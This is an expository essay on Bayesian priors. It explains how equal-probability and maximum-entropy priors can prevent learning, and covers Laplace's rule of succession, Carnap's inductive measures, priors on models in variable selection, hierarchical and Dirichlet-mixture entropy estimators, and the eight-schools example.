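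Updating every possible prior would give Martin a set that no data could narrow, so he uses the likelihood differently. He gives each candidate value of θ a "possibility" between 0 and 1, which is the share of repeated studies that would fit that value no better than the actual study does if the value were true. For a normal estimate, this is the two-sided P value. With the estimate of 8 points, an effect of 8 has possibility 1, an effect of 4 has 0.32 and an effect of 0 has 0.046.

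The possibility of a hypothesis is that of its best-fitting value. Its support, which Martin's theory calls necessity, is one minus the possibility of its negation. The claim that the tutoring effect is positive has a necessity of 0.954, compared with a probability of 0.977 under the flat prior. If the estimate had been 0.1 points, the claim that the effect exceeds 0.2 points in either direction would have a necessity of 0, compared with a probability of 0.96 under the flat prior. A false hypothesis gets a necessity above 0.95 in at most 5% of repeated studies.

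The drawback is that these numbers do not add up to one. With an estimate of 0.1 points, "the effect is positive" has a necessity of 0.02 and "the effect is zero or negative" has a necessity of 0. A school deciding whether to pay for tutoring would want to weigh the gains and losses by their probabilities, but the method gives it only wide bounds. Martin himself thinks that people rarely know literally nothing about the quantity of interest in applications, and he points to extensions of the method that use partial prior information.

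## Equal probability for every sequence or model

Walley had to exclude priors that data can barely move, and the simplest use of the principle of indifference produces a prior whose predictions data cannot move at all. Suppose eleven patients receive the same treatment, and we give each of the 2,048 possible sequences of successes and failures the same probability. After ten successes, only two sequences remain, one in which the eleventh patient recovers and one in which the patient doesn't. They started out equally probable, so the next success still has probability 1/2. It would also be 1/2 after ten failures or, in a longer trial, after a thousand successes.

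This prior amounts to being certain that patients recover independently at a rate of exactly 1/2. Laplace's two equally skilled players were the same case. We can instead treat the rate θ as an unknown that all the patients share and give it a uniform prior. A particular sequence with r successes in n trials then has probability

∫ θ^r (1−θ)^(n−r) dθ = r!(n−r)!/(n+1)!,

and dividing the probability of the sequence with one more success by this gives (r+1)/(n+2), Laplace's rule of succession. After ten successes in ten trials, the next has probability 11/12. The shared rate works as a hyperparameter, a parameter of the prior for individual outcomes, and each patient's result provides information about the next because it provides information about the rate.

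| Successes in ten trials | Sequences | Probability of this count, equal sequences | Probability of this count, uniform rate | Next success, equal sequences | Next success, uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Both priors give the first patient a 50% chance of recovery, but they give different probabilities for the total number of recoveries. With 100 patients, assigning equal probability to every sequence implies a 96% probability that between 40 and 60 recover, which is a strong assumption about the treatment.

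Learning doesn't require an unknown rate, either. Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) describes a version that the philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1918 and that two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found in 1799. An urn holds a fixed number of black and white balls, and every possible number of black balls is equally probable. If we draw ten balls without replacement and all are black, the next is black with probability 11/12, however many balls the urn held. A uniform prior on an unknown rate gives the same answer. Zabell explains the match through exchangeability, the judgement that reordering the outcomes would not change their joint probability. For exchangeable outcomes, the probabilities of the counts determine the probability of every sequence, and the urn and the uniform rate both make every count equally probable.

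### Carnap's two measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice when he tried to build a logic of induction, in which evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree. His state-descriptions completely specify which individuals have which properties, while his structure-descriptions specify only how many individuals have each combination of properties. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of four individuals and one property, which has 16 state-descriptions and 5 structure-descriptions. One measure gives each state-description probability 1/16. Another gives each structure-description 1/5 and divides it equally among its state-descriptions, so "all four have the property" gets 1/5 and each of the six ways for exactly two to have it gets 1/30. If the first three individuals have the property, the probability that the fourth has it is 1/2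 on the first measure and 4/5 on the second, which agrees with Laplace's rule.

In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap admitted that equal probability for state-descriptions looks natural, since before any experience there seems to be no reason to prefer one. He rejected it because of a case with 101 individuals. Under equal probability, whether 100, 50 or none of the first hundred have a given property, the last has it with probability 1/2. He wrote that adopting this measure would mean resolving "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

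Carnap thought that only the consequences of his preferred measure could justify it, not indifference. Structure-descriptions differ conspicuously in their logical features, so he saw no ground for calling them equally probable in advance. He chose the measure because it lets us learn from experience, which seems to me a more honest defence than an appeal to ignorance.

The measure also depends on which properties the language contains, much as the uniform prior for the next book on the shelf depended on the number of colours. Carnap's rule gives the next individual a probability of (r+w)/(n+k) of having a property that covers w of the k most specific combinations. If all ten patients recovered without side effects, the probability that the next one will too is 11/12 when "recovered without side effects" is the only property in the language. It is 11/14 when recovery and side effects are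 separate properties, because there are then four combinations instead of two.

Carnap later extended his measure to a whole family, with a number λ that sets how fast predictions move toward the observed frequency. For two outcomes, the next success has probability (r + λ/2)/(n + λ), so λ counts imaginary observations. After ten successes in ten trials:

| λ | Probability that the next trial succeeds |
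|---|---|
| 0 (observed frequency) | 1.00 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.52 |
| infinite (equal sequences) | 0.50 |

Equal probability for every sequence is therefore the end of the scale at which nobody ever learns.

Laplace's rule has its own weakness with general laws. After n successes in n trials, the probability that all of the first N trials succeed is (n+1)/(N+1). After ten successes, the probability is therefore 0.52 for ten more, 0.011 for a thousand more and zero for an endless run. Zabell writes that Broad's contemporaries saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability. One remedy is to assign positive prior probability to "always" and to "never". With a quarter on each and the rest spread evenly over the rates between, ten successes raise the probability of "always" to 0.85. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession*, an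 online essay, proposes a prior of this type, under which twelve successes in a row make the next one about 98% probable, compared with 93% under Laplace's rule.

### Maximum entropy over sequences

Maximum entropy leads back to the prior that cannot learn. Jaynes considered all 2^n sequences of successes and failures and supposed that we know only the expected number of successes, np. The maximum-entropy probability of a sequence with r successes is proportional to exp(λr), where λ is now the multiplier for the constraint. Summing over sequences gives Z = (e^λ + 1)^n, and the constraint requires λ = log(p/(1−p)). Each sequence then has probability

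p^r (1−p)^(n−r),

which is the standard model of independent trials with a known success rate p. If we expect seven successes in ten, the next trial succeeds with probability 0.7, whatever has happened so far.

Jaynes argued that the trials come out independent because the information concerned only individual trials. Assuming a correlation between them would lower the entropy, which he considered arbitrary. But learning about one patient from another requires a correlation. For ten trials, assigning equal probability to every sequence gives an entropy of 6.93 nats, while a uniform prior on the rate gives 5.85. Maximizing entropy therefore always yields the prior under which earlier trials have no effect on predictions, unless a constraint prevents it.

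Jaynes was deriving a model for data with a given rate, not recommending this as a prior for an unknown one. He knew that it would prevent learning in that role. A comment on the online post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* recalls the "poorly informed robot" of his last book, which gives every sequence the same probability and so keeps giving each outcome probability 1/2 however much it observes. He also showed that correlations enter if the information includes them. For example, fixing the expected frequencies of pairs of successive outcomes gives a chain in which each result depends on the one before. Requiring every count of successes to be equally probable gives Laplace's rule, because maximum entropy then spreads each count's probability evenly over the sequences with that count.

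### Which variables matter

The same mathematics applies to choosing variables for a regression. A researcher has k variables that might help predict an outcome, such as the activity of k genes that might help predict a disease. Each variable is either in the model or out of it, so each of the 2^k possible models corresponds to a sequence of k successes and failures. For many years, analysts routinely gave all models the same prior probability.

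Giving every model equal probability is the same as including each variable independently with probability 1/2. *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) describes a search through a million genes. Under this prior, the number of genes that matter has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so about 95% of the prior probability lies between 499,000 and 501,000, which no geneticist would believe.

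With equal model probabilities, the data can still inform us about each variable directly, whereas the patients' results could not inform us about the next patient. But we cannot learn about one variable from the others. If 900 of 1,000 variables turn out to be irrelevant, the prior probability that the next one is relevant is still 1/2. Testing more variables therefore produces more false positives. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, point out that the usual Bayesian penalty for complex models does not prevent this, because the Bayes factor between two given models does not change when the researcher adds more candidates.

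The remedy is again to treat a shared rate as unknown, here the probability p that a variable belongs in the model. With a uniform prior on p, a particular model with d of the k candidate variables has probability d!(k−d)!/(k+1)!. Harold Jeffreys had recommended the same probabilities by giving each model size from 0 to k a probability of 1/(k+1) and dividing it equally among the models of that size. This is Carnap's measure over structure-descriptions. Every variable still has a prior probability of 1/2, but adding one to a model with d variables now divides the model's prior probability by (k−d)/(d+1). With 30 candidates, adding the first variable divides the prior by 30 and adding the tenth divides it by 2.1. With 60 candidates, the factors are 60 and 5.1.

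Scott and Berger tested both priors on simulated data with ten real variables, whose coefficients ranged in size from 0.07 to 1.08, and a growing number of noise variables. The table shows how many variables had a posterior probability above one half of being in the model. In the last column, the analyst knows the true share of real variables.

| Noise variables | Equal models: real, false | Uniform rate: real, false | Known share: real, false |
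|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 0 | 9, 0 | 10, 0 |
| 10 | 7, 2 | 7, 1 | 7, 2 |
| 40 | 7, 5 | 6, 0 | 6, 1 |
| 90 | 7, 10 | 4, 0 | 5, 0 |

With 90 noise variables, equal model probabilities give more false discoveries than true ones. A uniform prior on the inclusion rate p gives no false discoveries, but it loses three real variables. One of them has a coefficient of 0.35, and its posterior probability falls from 0.89 with one noise variable to 0.05 with 90. Most of this loss is due to the difficulty of the problem, since even an analyst who knows the true share of real variables finds only five. With a single noise variable, the uniform prior helps the weak variables, because most of the candidates are real and this raises the estimate of p.

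Berger and colleagues report a 2021 study of 4,088 genes by García-Donato and Mark Steel that used both priors. Under the uniform rate, one gene clearly mattered, with a posterior probability of 0.97, and 97% of the genes had a probability below 0.005. With equal model probabilities, most genes stayed near 0.5, so about half of them might have been important. Nobody knows which genes truly matter, and the simulation suggests that the uniform rate may have missed some weak effects. But the probabilities near 0.5 are weak evidence about the genes because they mostly repeat the prior.

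### When the full model wins

The uniform rate failed in a Spanish study of childhood obesity with 47 candidate variables and 591 observations. It gave the highest probability to the model with all 47 variables, which Berger and colleagues call scientifically unviable.

This happens because the factor (k−d)/(d+1) drops below 1 once a model has half the variables. Each further variable then raises the prior, and the last one multiplies it by 47. The single full model gets the whole 1/48 for its size, while about 52 billion models with 12 variables share the same amount, so the full model has about 52 billion times the prior probability of any one of them. The models that won under the different priors imply that the data favoured the best 12-variable model over the full one by a factor of between 1.5 and 14 billion. This is very strong evidence, but the prior ratio of 52 billion outweighed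 it.

The same prior that critics of Laplace said gave too little probability to an unbroken run of successes here gives too much to the corresponding model, in which every variable matters. Whether 1/(k+1) is a reasonable probability for "all of them" depends on the subject, and it is too high for 47 questions about children's diet and habits.

The failure is narrower than it first appears. The full model includes all 47 variables, so its posterior probability cannot exceed the lowest posterior probability of any variable, which is 0.20. Only 16 variables have a probability above one half.

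Estimating p from the data can be worse than averaging over it. Scott and Berger show that if the full model has the highest marginal likelihood, even by a small margin, the best-fitting value of p is exactly 1, because any other value would put some weight on models that predict the data less well. The analysis then gives the full model probability 1. It does the same for the empty model when that model has the highest marginal likelihood.

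### Priors that favour smaller models

Berger and colleagues compare six alternatives that aim to favour small models only as much as necessary. Five of them appear below with the two older priors. "Beta(1, 2)" is a prior on p whose density falls steadily from its highest value at 0 to zero at 1. "Hierarchical" replaces the 2 with an unknown number that has its own hyperprior. "Harmonic" gives models with d variables a total probability proportional to 1/(d+1). "Half-p" makes p uniform between 0 and just over 1/2. "Half-k" gives equal probability to each model size up to half the variables, and to each individual model beyond that.

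| Prior | Prior probability of each variable | Prior probability of the full model | Variables in the most probable model | Variables above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rate | 0.50 | 0.021 | 47 | 16 |
| Harmonic | 0.21 | 0.005 | 47 | 16 |
| Hierarchical | 0.22 | 0.002 | 12 | 16 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.0009 | 12 | 16 |
| Half-k | 0.29 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 12 | 16 |
| Half-p | 0.26 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 12 | 14 |
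| Equal models | 0.50 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 15 | 16 |

A natural requirement is that no individual model have a higher prior probability than a smaller one. Among the alternatives, only half-k and half-p meet it. Berger and colleagues prove that this requirement forces the full model's prior probability to shrink roughly like 2^−k, because there are so many mid-sized models. With 47 variables, these two priors give almost no probability to models with more than 34, which nearly rules out in advance that most of the variables matter. The other priors don't rule this out, but they still favour the very largest models over slightly smaller ones.

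A second choice is how each variable's prior probability should change as the list of candidates grows. Under the harmonic prior, it falls from 0.24 with 20 candidates to 0.17 with 200, and eventually approaches zero. That makes sense if the researcher is adding irrelevant variables. Under Beta(1, 2), it stays at one third, which makes sense if every addition has a real scientific case, because adding a plausible variable shouldn't make the others less plausible.

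The sixth alternative, a mixture of Poisson distributions, has a mean of about 1.5 relevant variables, however many candidates there are. In the obesity study it gave only ten variables a probability above one half, and Berger and colleagues reject it as much too severe. They say the same of the prior that Womack, Taylor-Rodríguez and Fuentes (2015) recommend in *The matryoshka doll prior*. That prior treats each model as a null hypothesis against all the larger models that contain it, and fixes the ratio of their prior probabilities. For long lists of candidate variables, the number of relevant ones then follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 0.7 or 1 in the default versions. Womack and colleagues call the resulting correction "just-right". The two groups disagree about how many variables one should expect to matter, which cannot be determined from indifference.

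Berger and colleagues say they could not reach a definitive conclusion. They suggest half-p for analysts who accept that large models get almost no probability, the harmonic prior for those who want to keep large models but let each variable's probability decline, and Beta(1, 2) or the hierarchical prior for everyone else. Their suggestion of the harmonic prior is hard to reconcile with their case against the uniform rate, because in the obesity study the harmonic prior, like the uniform rate, made the full model the most probable.

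In that study, the choice of prior matters much less if the analyst reports a probability for each variable instead of a single best model. Under each of the seven priors in the table, including the one with equal model probabilities, between 14 and 16 variables have a probability above one half. With 4,088 genes, however, the probabilities of individual variables depended on the prior, so reporting them would not have helped.

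## Spreading the prior over a summary: averages and entropies

Assigning equal probability to every sequence nearly fixes the number of successes in advance. A uniform prior on a shared success rate makes that number uncertain again. The same problem and remedy apply to other summaries of many unknown quantities, such as their average or entropy.

### A hundred quantities and their average

Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, considers 100 unknown quantities, each with an independent uniform prior between 0 and 100. Each has a standard deviation of 100/√12, or 28.9, so their average has a standard deviation of 2.89. An analyst who chose this prior to express ignorance is therefore almost certain that the average lies between 41 and 59. Because the quantities are independent, learning that the first 99 average 5 would leave the expected value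 of the last at 50.

Suppose that the analyst instead fixes the expected value of the average, T, at some μ well below 100. Maximum entropy then gives each quantity an exponential distribution with mean μ, and the joint density is

p(x | μ) = μ^(−100) · exp(−100T/μ).

With a known μ, the quantities are still independent, and T has a standard deviation of only μ/10. Brewer therefore treats μ as an unknown hyperparameter, with log μ uniform between −5 and 5, so μ can be anything from 0.007 to 148. The prior for T is then spread almost evenly on the logarithmic scale, and its central 95% runs from about 0.01 to 115. If the first 99 quantities average 5, the expected value of the last is now also about 5.

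The top of this range does not fit the original limit of 100, because an exponential distribution with mean 100 puts 37% of its probability above 100. The model therefore suits positive quantities without a firm upper limit.

### The constraint behind a hierarchical prior

An average of exponential distributions with different means is not itself exponential, so averaging over μ seems to abandon maximum entropy. Brewer proves that the resulting prior is still a maximum-entropy distribution, but under a different constraint. The argument has three steps:

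1. Suppose that T can only be 1, 2 or 3. The probability that T = 1 is the expected value of a function that equals 1 when T = 1 and 0 otherwise. Fixing the whole distribution of T therefore means fixing three expected values, which the usual method can handle.
2. The solution multiplies the starting density π(x) by one factor where T = 1, another where T = 2 and a third where T = 3. In general, p(x) is proportional to π(x)·g(T), where the function g makes the distribution of T come out as required.
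3. The hierarchical prior is ∫ p(μ) μ^(−100) exp(−100T/μ) dμ. This integral depends on the quantities only through T, so it has the form π(x)·g(T) with a constant π.

The hierarchical prior therefore maximizes entropy for a given distribution of T, whereas the exponential prior with known μ maximizes it for a given expected value of T. The proof works for any family derived by fixing expected values. Laplace's rule is an example, with a uniform distribution for the count of successes. If several expected values are fixed, the constraint is on the joint distribution of all the summaries.

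Multiplying π(x) by a function of T changes the probabilities of different values of T, but not the relative probabilities of two sets of quantities with the same T. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) and Caticha derive the general form of this result, Jeffrey's rule, which revises the distribution of one variable and keeps all probabilities conditional on that variable. The rule is named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Brewer's example, the hyperprior expresses uncertainty about the average, and given the average, every set of 100 positive numbers with that average is equally probable.

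The second assumption is strong. In a typical set with an average of 20, about 37% of the numbers exceed 20 and 22% are below 5. If the real quantities all lie between 19 and 21, the data will show that μ is close to 20, but the analyst will still give the next quantity a 22% chance of being below 5, and no hyperprior on μ can correct this.

Learning about the spread requires a second summary. Brewer's other example uses the sum and the sum of squares of 100 quantities that may be positive or negative. A uniform prior between −100 and 100 on each quantity implies that their average is 0 ± 5.8 and their root mean square is 58 ± 2.6. Fixing the expected values of the two summaries leads to a normal distribution, and hyperpriors on its mean and standard deviation then make both summaries widely uncertain. But the analyst still assumes a normal shape, and so would be surprised by a few extreme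 values.

The analyst also can't get every distribution of T this way. Since T varies by about 10% around μ, no hyperprior on μ can give T a narrower distribution than that. Brewer notes that it is hard to find the function g that gives T a chosen distribution. In practice, the analyst picks a hyperprior, calculates the distribution it implies for T and checks whether that is acceptable.

*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) calls the agreement between Jeffrey's rule and maximum entropy a fluke. When the evidence sets only lower limits on some probabilities, the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule can differ from the maximum-entropy answer. The two do agree when the distribution of T is fully specified, as in Brewer's theorem. But the objection affects the justification, because it implies that we should keep the conditional probabilities only if we judge that we have learned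 nothing about them, not because a formula preserves them.

The theorem also clarifies the conflict that Friedman and Shimony found between maximum entropy and conditioning. In their example of a spinner numbered 1 to 7, learning the expected value could never raise the probability of a 4. An analyst who puts a hyperprior on the expected value avoids the conflict, because the starting distribution is then defined as the average of the revised ones. But this average gives a 4 a probability below 1/7, so an analyst using this method cannot be uncertain about the expected value and also consider all seven numbers equally probable.

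### A thousand outcomes and their entropy

Researchers often want to know the entropy of a distribution. Neuroscientists, for example, use it to measure how varied a cell's responses are. They must estimate H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ from N observations, where q₁, …, q_K are the unknown probabilities of the K possible outcomes. H is in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. With 1,000 outcomes, H can range from 0 to 9.97 bits.

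Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, examined the usual priors for this problem, the Dirichlet family. Its density is proportional to

q₁^(β−1) · q₂^(β−1) · … · q_K^(β−1),

for probabilities that add up to one. With two outcomes, this is the Beta(β, β) prior. If outcome i occurs nᵢ times, the posterior mean of qᵢ is (nᵢ+β)/(N+Kβ), so the prior adds β imaginary observations to every outcome. Setting β = 1 gives a flat prior over all possible distributions, and β = 1/2 gives Jeffreys's prior.

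Before any data, the mean and variance of the entropy in nats are

ξ(β) = ψ(Kβ+1) − ψ(β+1),

σ²(β) = ψ′(β+1)·(β+1)/(Kβ+1) − ψ′(Kβ+1),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ, and ψ′ is its derivative. For the flat prior, the mean simplifies to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. With K = 1,000 this is 6.485 nats, or 9.36 bits, and the standard deviation is 0.017 nats, or 0.025 bits. A distribution that is uniform over 512 of the 1,000 outcomes has an entropy of 9 bits, which is more than 14 standard deviations below the mean.

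| β | Prior mean of the entropy (bits) | Prior standard deviation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 9.36 | 0.025 |
| 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 8.91 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.25 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.44 | 0.61 |

The reason is the same as for Brewer's average. Drawing a distribution from the flat prior is the same as drawing 1,000 independent exponential numbers and dividing each by their total. The entropy is then roughly an average of 1,000 independent terms, and their fluctuations cancel. The prior in the last row is nearly the widest that any fixed β allows, but it still covers only a small part of the range from 0 to 9.97.

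Small samples barely change this. Suppose only 32 of the 1,000 listed outcomes ever occur, all equally probable, so the true entropy is 5 bits. A typical sample of 30 has 12 outcomes that appear once, six that appear twice and two that appear three times. With the flat prior, the posterior mean of the entropy is then 9.35 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.025 bits. This mean is within 0.01 bits of the prior mean and more than 170 posterior standard deviations above the true entropy.

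Adjusting β does not solve the problem in general. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, proved that, whatever the Dirichlet parameters, the entropy estimate needs many more observations than there are outcomes (K) in the worst case, as does the entropy of the observed frequencies. The best known estimators need only somewhat more than K/log K observations.

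### A hyperprior that flattens the entropy

One solution would be to divide a Dirichlet density by the density it implies for H and multiply by the desired density for H. This would give H exactly the desired distribution and leave the relative probabilities of distributions with the same entropy unchanged, as Jeffrey's rule requires. Nemenman and colleagues considered this, but nobody had calculated the implied density of H.

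They used the narrowness of the Dirichlet priors instead. For each β, the prior for the entropy has a sharp peak at ξ(β), which moves from 0 to the maximum entropy as β goes from 0 to infinity. A hyperprior for β proportional to dξ/dβ makes the peak equally likely to be anywhere in that range, so the resulting prior for the entropy is nearly flat.

After the data, each β gets a weight equal to its hyperprior density times the probability of the data given β, which is

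∏ᵢ β(β+1)…(β+nᵢ−1) / [κ(κ+1)…(κ+N−1)], with κ = Kβ,

where outcomes that never occurred contribute a factor of 1. The estimate is the average of the posterior mean entropies for each β, using these weights. For the sample of 30 above, the probability of the data is highest at a β of about 0.026, and the methods give these estimates:

| Method | Estimated entropy (true value 5.0 bits) |
|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 4.2 |
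| Dirichlet, β = 1 | 9.35 |
| Dirichlet, β = 1/2 | 8.9 |
| Dirichlet, β = 1/1,000 | 3.9 |
| Mixture over β | 5.6 |

The posterior standard deviation for the mixture is about 0.5 bits, so the true value is a little more than one standard deviation away.

Nemenman and colleagues tested the mixture on three distributions over 1,000 outcomes, with low, medium and nearly maximal entropy. In all three, the error fell to about 10% with only 30 observations and was generally consistent with the posterior standard deviation. Estimates from a fixed β or from observed frequencies had far larger errors until there were more than 100 observations. *Symmetric Structure and Motivic Transformation in Melodies, Phrases, and Themes* (2026) applies the method to musical patterns, where observed frequencies give an entropy of exactly zero for any piece that stays within one category.

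Brewer's theorem also applies to this mixture. The Dirichlet density is proportional to exp[(β−1)·Σ log qᵢ], so it is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given expected value of Σ log qᵢ. Averaging over β therefore fixes the distribution of Σ log qᵢ and leaves all distributions with the same sum equally probable. The entropy becomes uncertain only because it tends to rise and fall with that sum. The mixture still includes an assumption about the shape of the distribution, just as Brewer's exponential model includes one about the spread.

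### Why repeated outcomes matter

Thirty observations are too few to estimate 1,000 probabilities, but enough to estimate how often an outcome repeats. Under a Dirichlet prior, the second observation matches the first with probability (1+β)/(1+Kβ). With 1,000 outcomes, this probability is 0.2% for β = 1, 4.9% for β = 0.02 and 50% for β = 0.001. In the sample of 30, 12 of the 435 pairs match, or 2.8%, which rules out both β = 1 and β = 0.001.

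The physicist Shang-keng Ma had already used repeats to estimate entropy when all outcomes are equally probable. With M such outcomes, we expect N observations to contain N(N−1)/(2M) matching pairs. Twelve matches among 435 pairs therefore give an estimate of about 36 outcomes, or 5.2 bits. The expected number of matches grows roughly with the square of the sample size, so repeats start to appear once N is around the square root of M. For an entropy of 10 bits, that is about 32 observations.

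Nemenman, in *Inference of Entropies of Discrete Random Variables with Unknown Cardinalities*, explains why outcomes seen only once tell us little. Such an outcome may have a substantial probability, or it may be one of a vast number of very rare outcomes, one of which was bound to turn up. An outcome seen twice is almost certainly not one of the rare ones. When repeats are few, the estimate depends only on N and on Δ, the number of observations minus the number of distinct outcomes. For a very large K, it is approximately

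H ≈ 2 log N − log 2 + 0.577 − ψ(Δ) nats, with variance ψ′(Δ).

With 100 observations and five repeats, the Dirichlet mixture gives an entropy of 10.9 bits with a standard deviation of 0.7. The precision depends on the number of repeats, not the sample size. Ma's calculation gives about 10 bits for the same data because it assumes all outcomes are equally probable, whereas the Dirichlet mixture allows for many outcomes rarer than the ones we have seen. Five repeats are too few to check either assumption.

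### Distributions with the wrong tail

The Dirichlet mixture estimates the tail of a distribution (its many rare outcomes) from the common outcomes that repeat in the sample. This fails if the tail does not have the shape that the mixture implies. In Nemenman's counterexample, one outcome has probability 1/2 and the rest share the other half equally. If there are a million of these, the true entropy is 11 bits. In a typical sample of 30, the common outcome appears 15 times and 15 others appear once each, and the mixture gives an estimate of about 4 bits. With 1,000 observations, the estimate is still about 7 bits.

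Nemenman and colleagues also tried less extreme cases, including Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common outcome has a probability proportional to 1/i, roughly as for words in a text. The estimates were nearly as good as before, except that between 100 and 1,000 observations they were about two posterior standard deviations from the truth. The best-fitting β rose steadily from 0.09 with 100 observations to 0.49 with 10,000, whereas it stayed near 0.02 for a distribution that the mixture fits. An analyst can therefore detect a poor fit by repeating the estimate on parts of the data and checking whether β drifts.

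### An unknown number of outcomes

K, the number of possible outcomes, is often unknown. Nemenman's example is sequences of seven characters in printed English. An alphabet of 29 characters allows about 17 billion such sequences, but only a tiny fraction ever occur. Putting a prior on K and learning it from the data does not work, because the probability of the data is always highest when K equals the number of outcomes already seen. Nemenman recommends using an upper limit for K, or even an infinite K, since the estimate converges as K grows, provided the data contain repeats.

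Even with infinite K, the prior still makes an assumption about the tail. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, replaced the Dirichlet family with the Pitman–Yor process, a prior over distributions with infinitely many outcomes. Its concentration α determines how evenly the probability is spread over the common outcomes, and its discount d determines the tail. If d is zero, the probabilities fall exponentially with rank. Otherwise, the i-th largest is roughly proportional to i^(−1/d). The expected entropy under this prior is ψ(α+1) − ψ(1−d) nats.

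Fixed values of α and d again give a narrow prior for the entropy, so Archer and colleagues averaged over both to make it approximately flat from zero to infinity. That prior is improper, but the estimate is guaranteed to be finite if the data contain at least two repeats. They also had to choose how to weight pairs of α and d that give the same expected entropy. For example, α = 10.8 with d = 0 and α = 0 with d = 0.71 both give 3 nats, but rare outcomes matter far more in the second case. More weight on heavy tails leads to higher estimates and wider intervals. Archer and colleagues chose a weighting that gave good results and suggested that users adapt it to their data.

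In their tests on the words of *Moby Dick*, the new estimator was slightly too high and the version with d = 0 slightly too low, compared with the estimate from the full text. Both were closer than the other estimators, but the version with d = 0 was overconfident, and no method's estimate had stabilized even with all 217,826 words. For 1,000 equally probable outcomes, both were somewhat too high, while a non-Bayesian method that estimates the total probability of the unseen outcomes was almost exact.

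Hernández, Roman and Nemenman (2022), in *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation*, worked out how the Pitman–Yor estimator infers the tail from the repeats. It infers a short tail if repeats are very common or spread over many outcomes, and a long one if they are moderate in number and concentrated in a few outcomes. The estimate is then roughly the entropy of the observed frequencies, scaled down by the share of probability in the well-observed part, plus an amount for the tail. No estimator is unbiased for every distribution when the data are this sparse, but an analyst can use the number and spread of repeats to see which tail the estimate relies on.

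More recent methods also depend on the tail. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, choose α and d by minimizing an upper limit on the mismatch between the model and the true distribution, because their goal is to correct the bias rather than identify the true model. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) notes that the worst-case guarantees of Bayesian methods typically require the prior's tail to decay at the right rate, which nobody knows in advance. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, avoid a prior and estimate the probability of the unseen outcomes directly. In simulations with ten observations, SENECA had the lowest average error of the methods compared whenever there were more outcomes than observations. It still needs an estimate of how many outcomes remain unseen, and it treats them as equally probable.

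### A flat prior on entropy is not objective

Archer and colleagues state in a footnote that making the prior flat in entropy does not make it objective. Jeffreys's rule gives the Dirichlet prior with β = 1/2. This prior nearly fixes the entropy because the rule is meant for the individual probabilities, not for quantities derived from them, such as entropy. The same conflict arose for the sum of squares of a hundred means.

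The choice of scale matters here too. Two raised to the power of the entropy in bits is the number of equally probable outcomes that would have the same entropy. With K = 1,000, a prior that is flat in entropy gives a probability of one half to this number being below 32, while a prior that is flat in the number itself gives that range only 3%. An ecologist who thinks of diversity as an effective number of species could reasonably prefer the second prior, and the two would give different estimates when the sample has few repeats.

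A good estimate of the entropy also does not imply good estimates of the probabilities. Nemenman and colleagues had less reason to expect their mixture to recover the individual probabilities of a distribution unlike those it typically generates. In the sample of 30 from 32 equally probable outcomes, the best-fitting β gives each outcome that appeared once a probability of about 0.018 and each that appeared three times about 0.054, although the true probability of each is 0.031.

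## Estimating the prior from several groups

The mixture over β weighted Dirichlet priors by how well they fit the sample. The same idea works when each of several groups, such as schools or stars, has its own unknown quantity and a noisy estimate of it. Together, the estimates show roughly how much the groups differ, and the analyst can use this information to set the prior for each group.

The standard example is a study of coaching for the SAT, the American college admission test. Rubin (1981), in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, analysed separate randomized experiments in eight high schools. The estimated effects on the verbal score, which runs from 200 to 800, ranged from −3 to 28 points. School A had the largest, with a standard error of 15. With a separate flat prior for each school, School A's estimate stays at 28, and its true effect has a probability of one half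 of being even larger.

### A model with two levels

Let yⱼ be the estimate for school j, sⱼ its standard error and θⱼ the true effect. The model has three parts:

1. Given the true effect, the estimate has normal error: yⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, sⱼ²).
2. The true effects vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ: θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²).
3. The mean μ and the spread τ are unknown, so they have a prior of their own, the hyperprior.

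The first part is the single-study model from the first section. The second replaces the fixed prior with one whose parameters, μ and τ, the analyst can estimate from the eight schools. A single school would provide no evidence about them. The calculations below use a flat hyperprior on both parameters, a choice that needs its own justification. The model treats each sⱼ as known, which the course notes *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* justify on the grounds that each school's experiment included more than thirty students.

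### Why the groups can share a prior

The model assumes that the analyst cannot tell the schools apart in advance, though coaching may work better in some than in others. According to the textbook account quoted in TensorFlow's *Eight Schools*, there was no prior reason to think that any programme was more effective than another, or that some were more alike than others. The eight effects are therefore exchangeable, like the patients' outcomes in an earlier section, so shuffling the schools' labels should not change the effects' joint prior.

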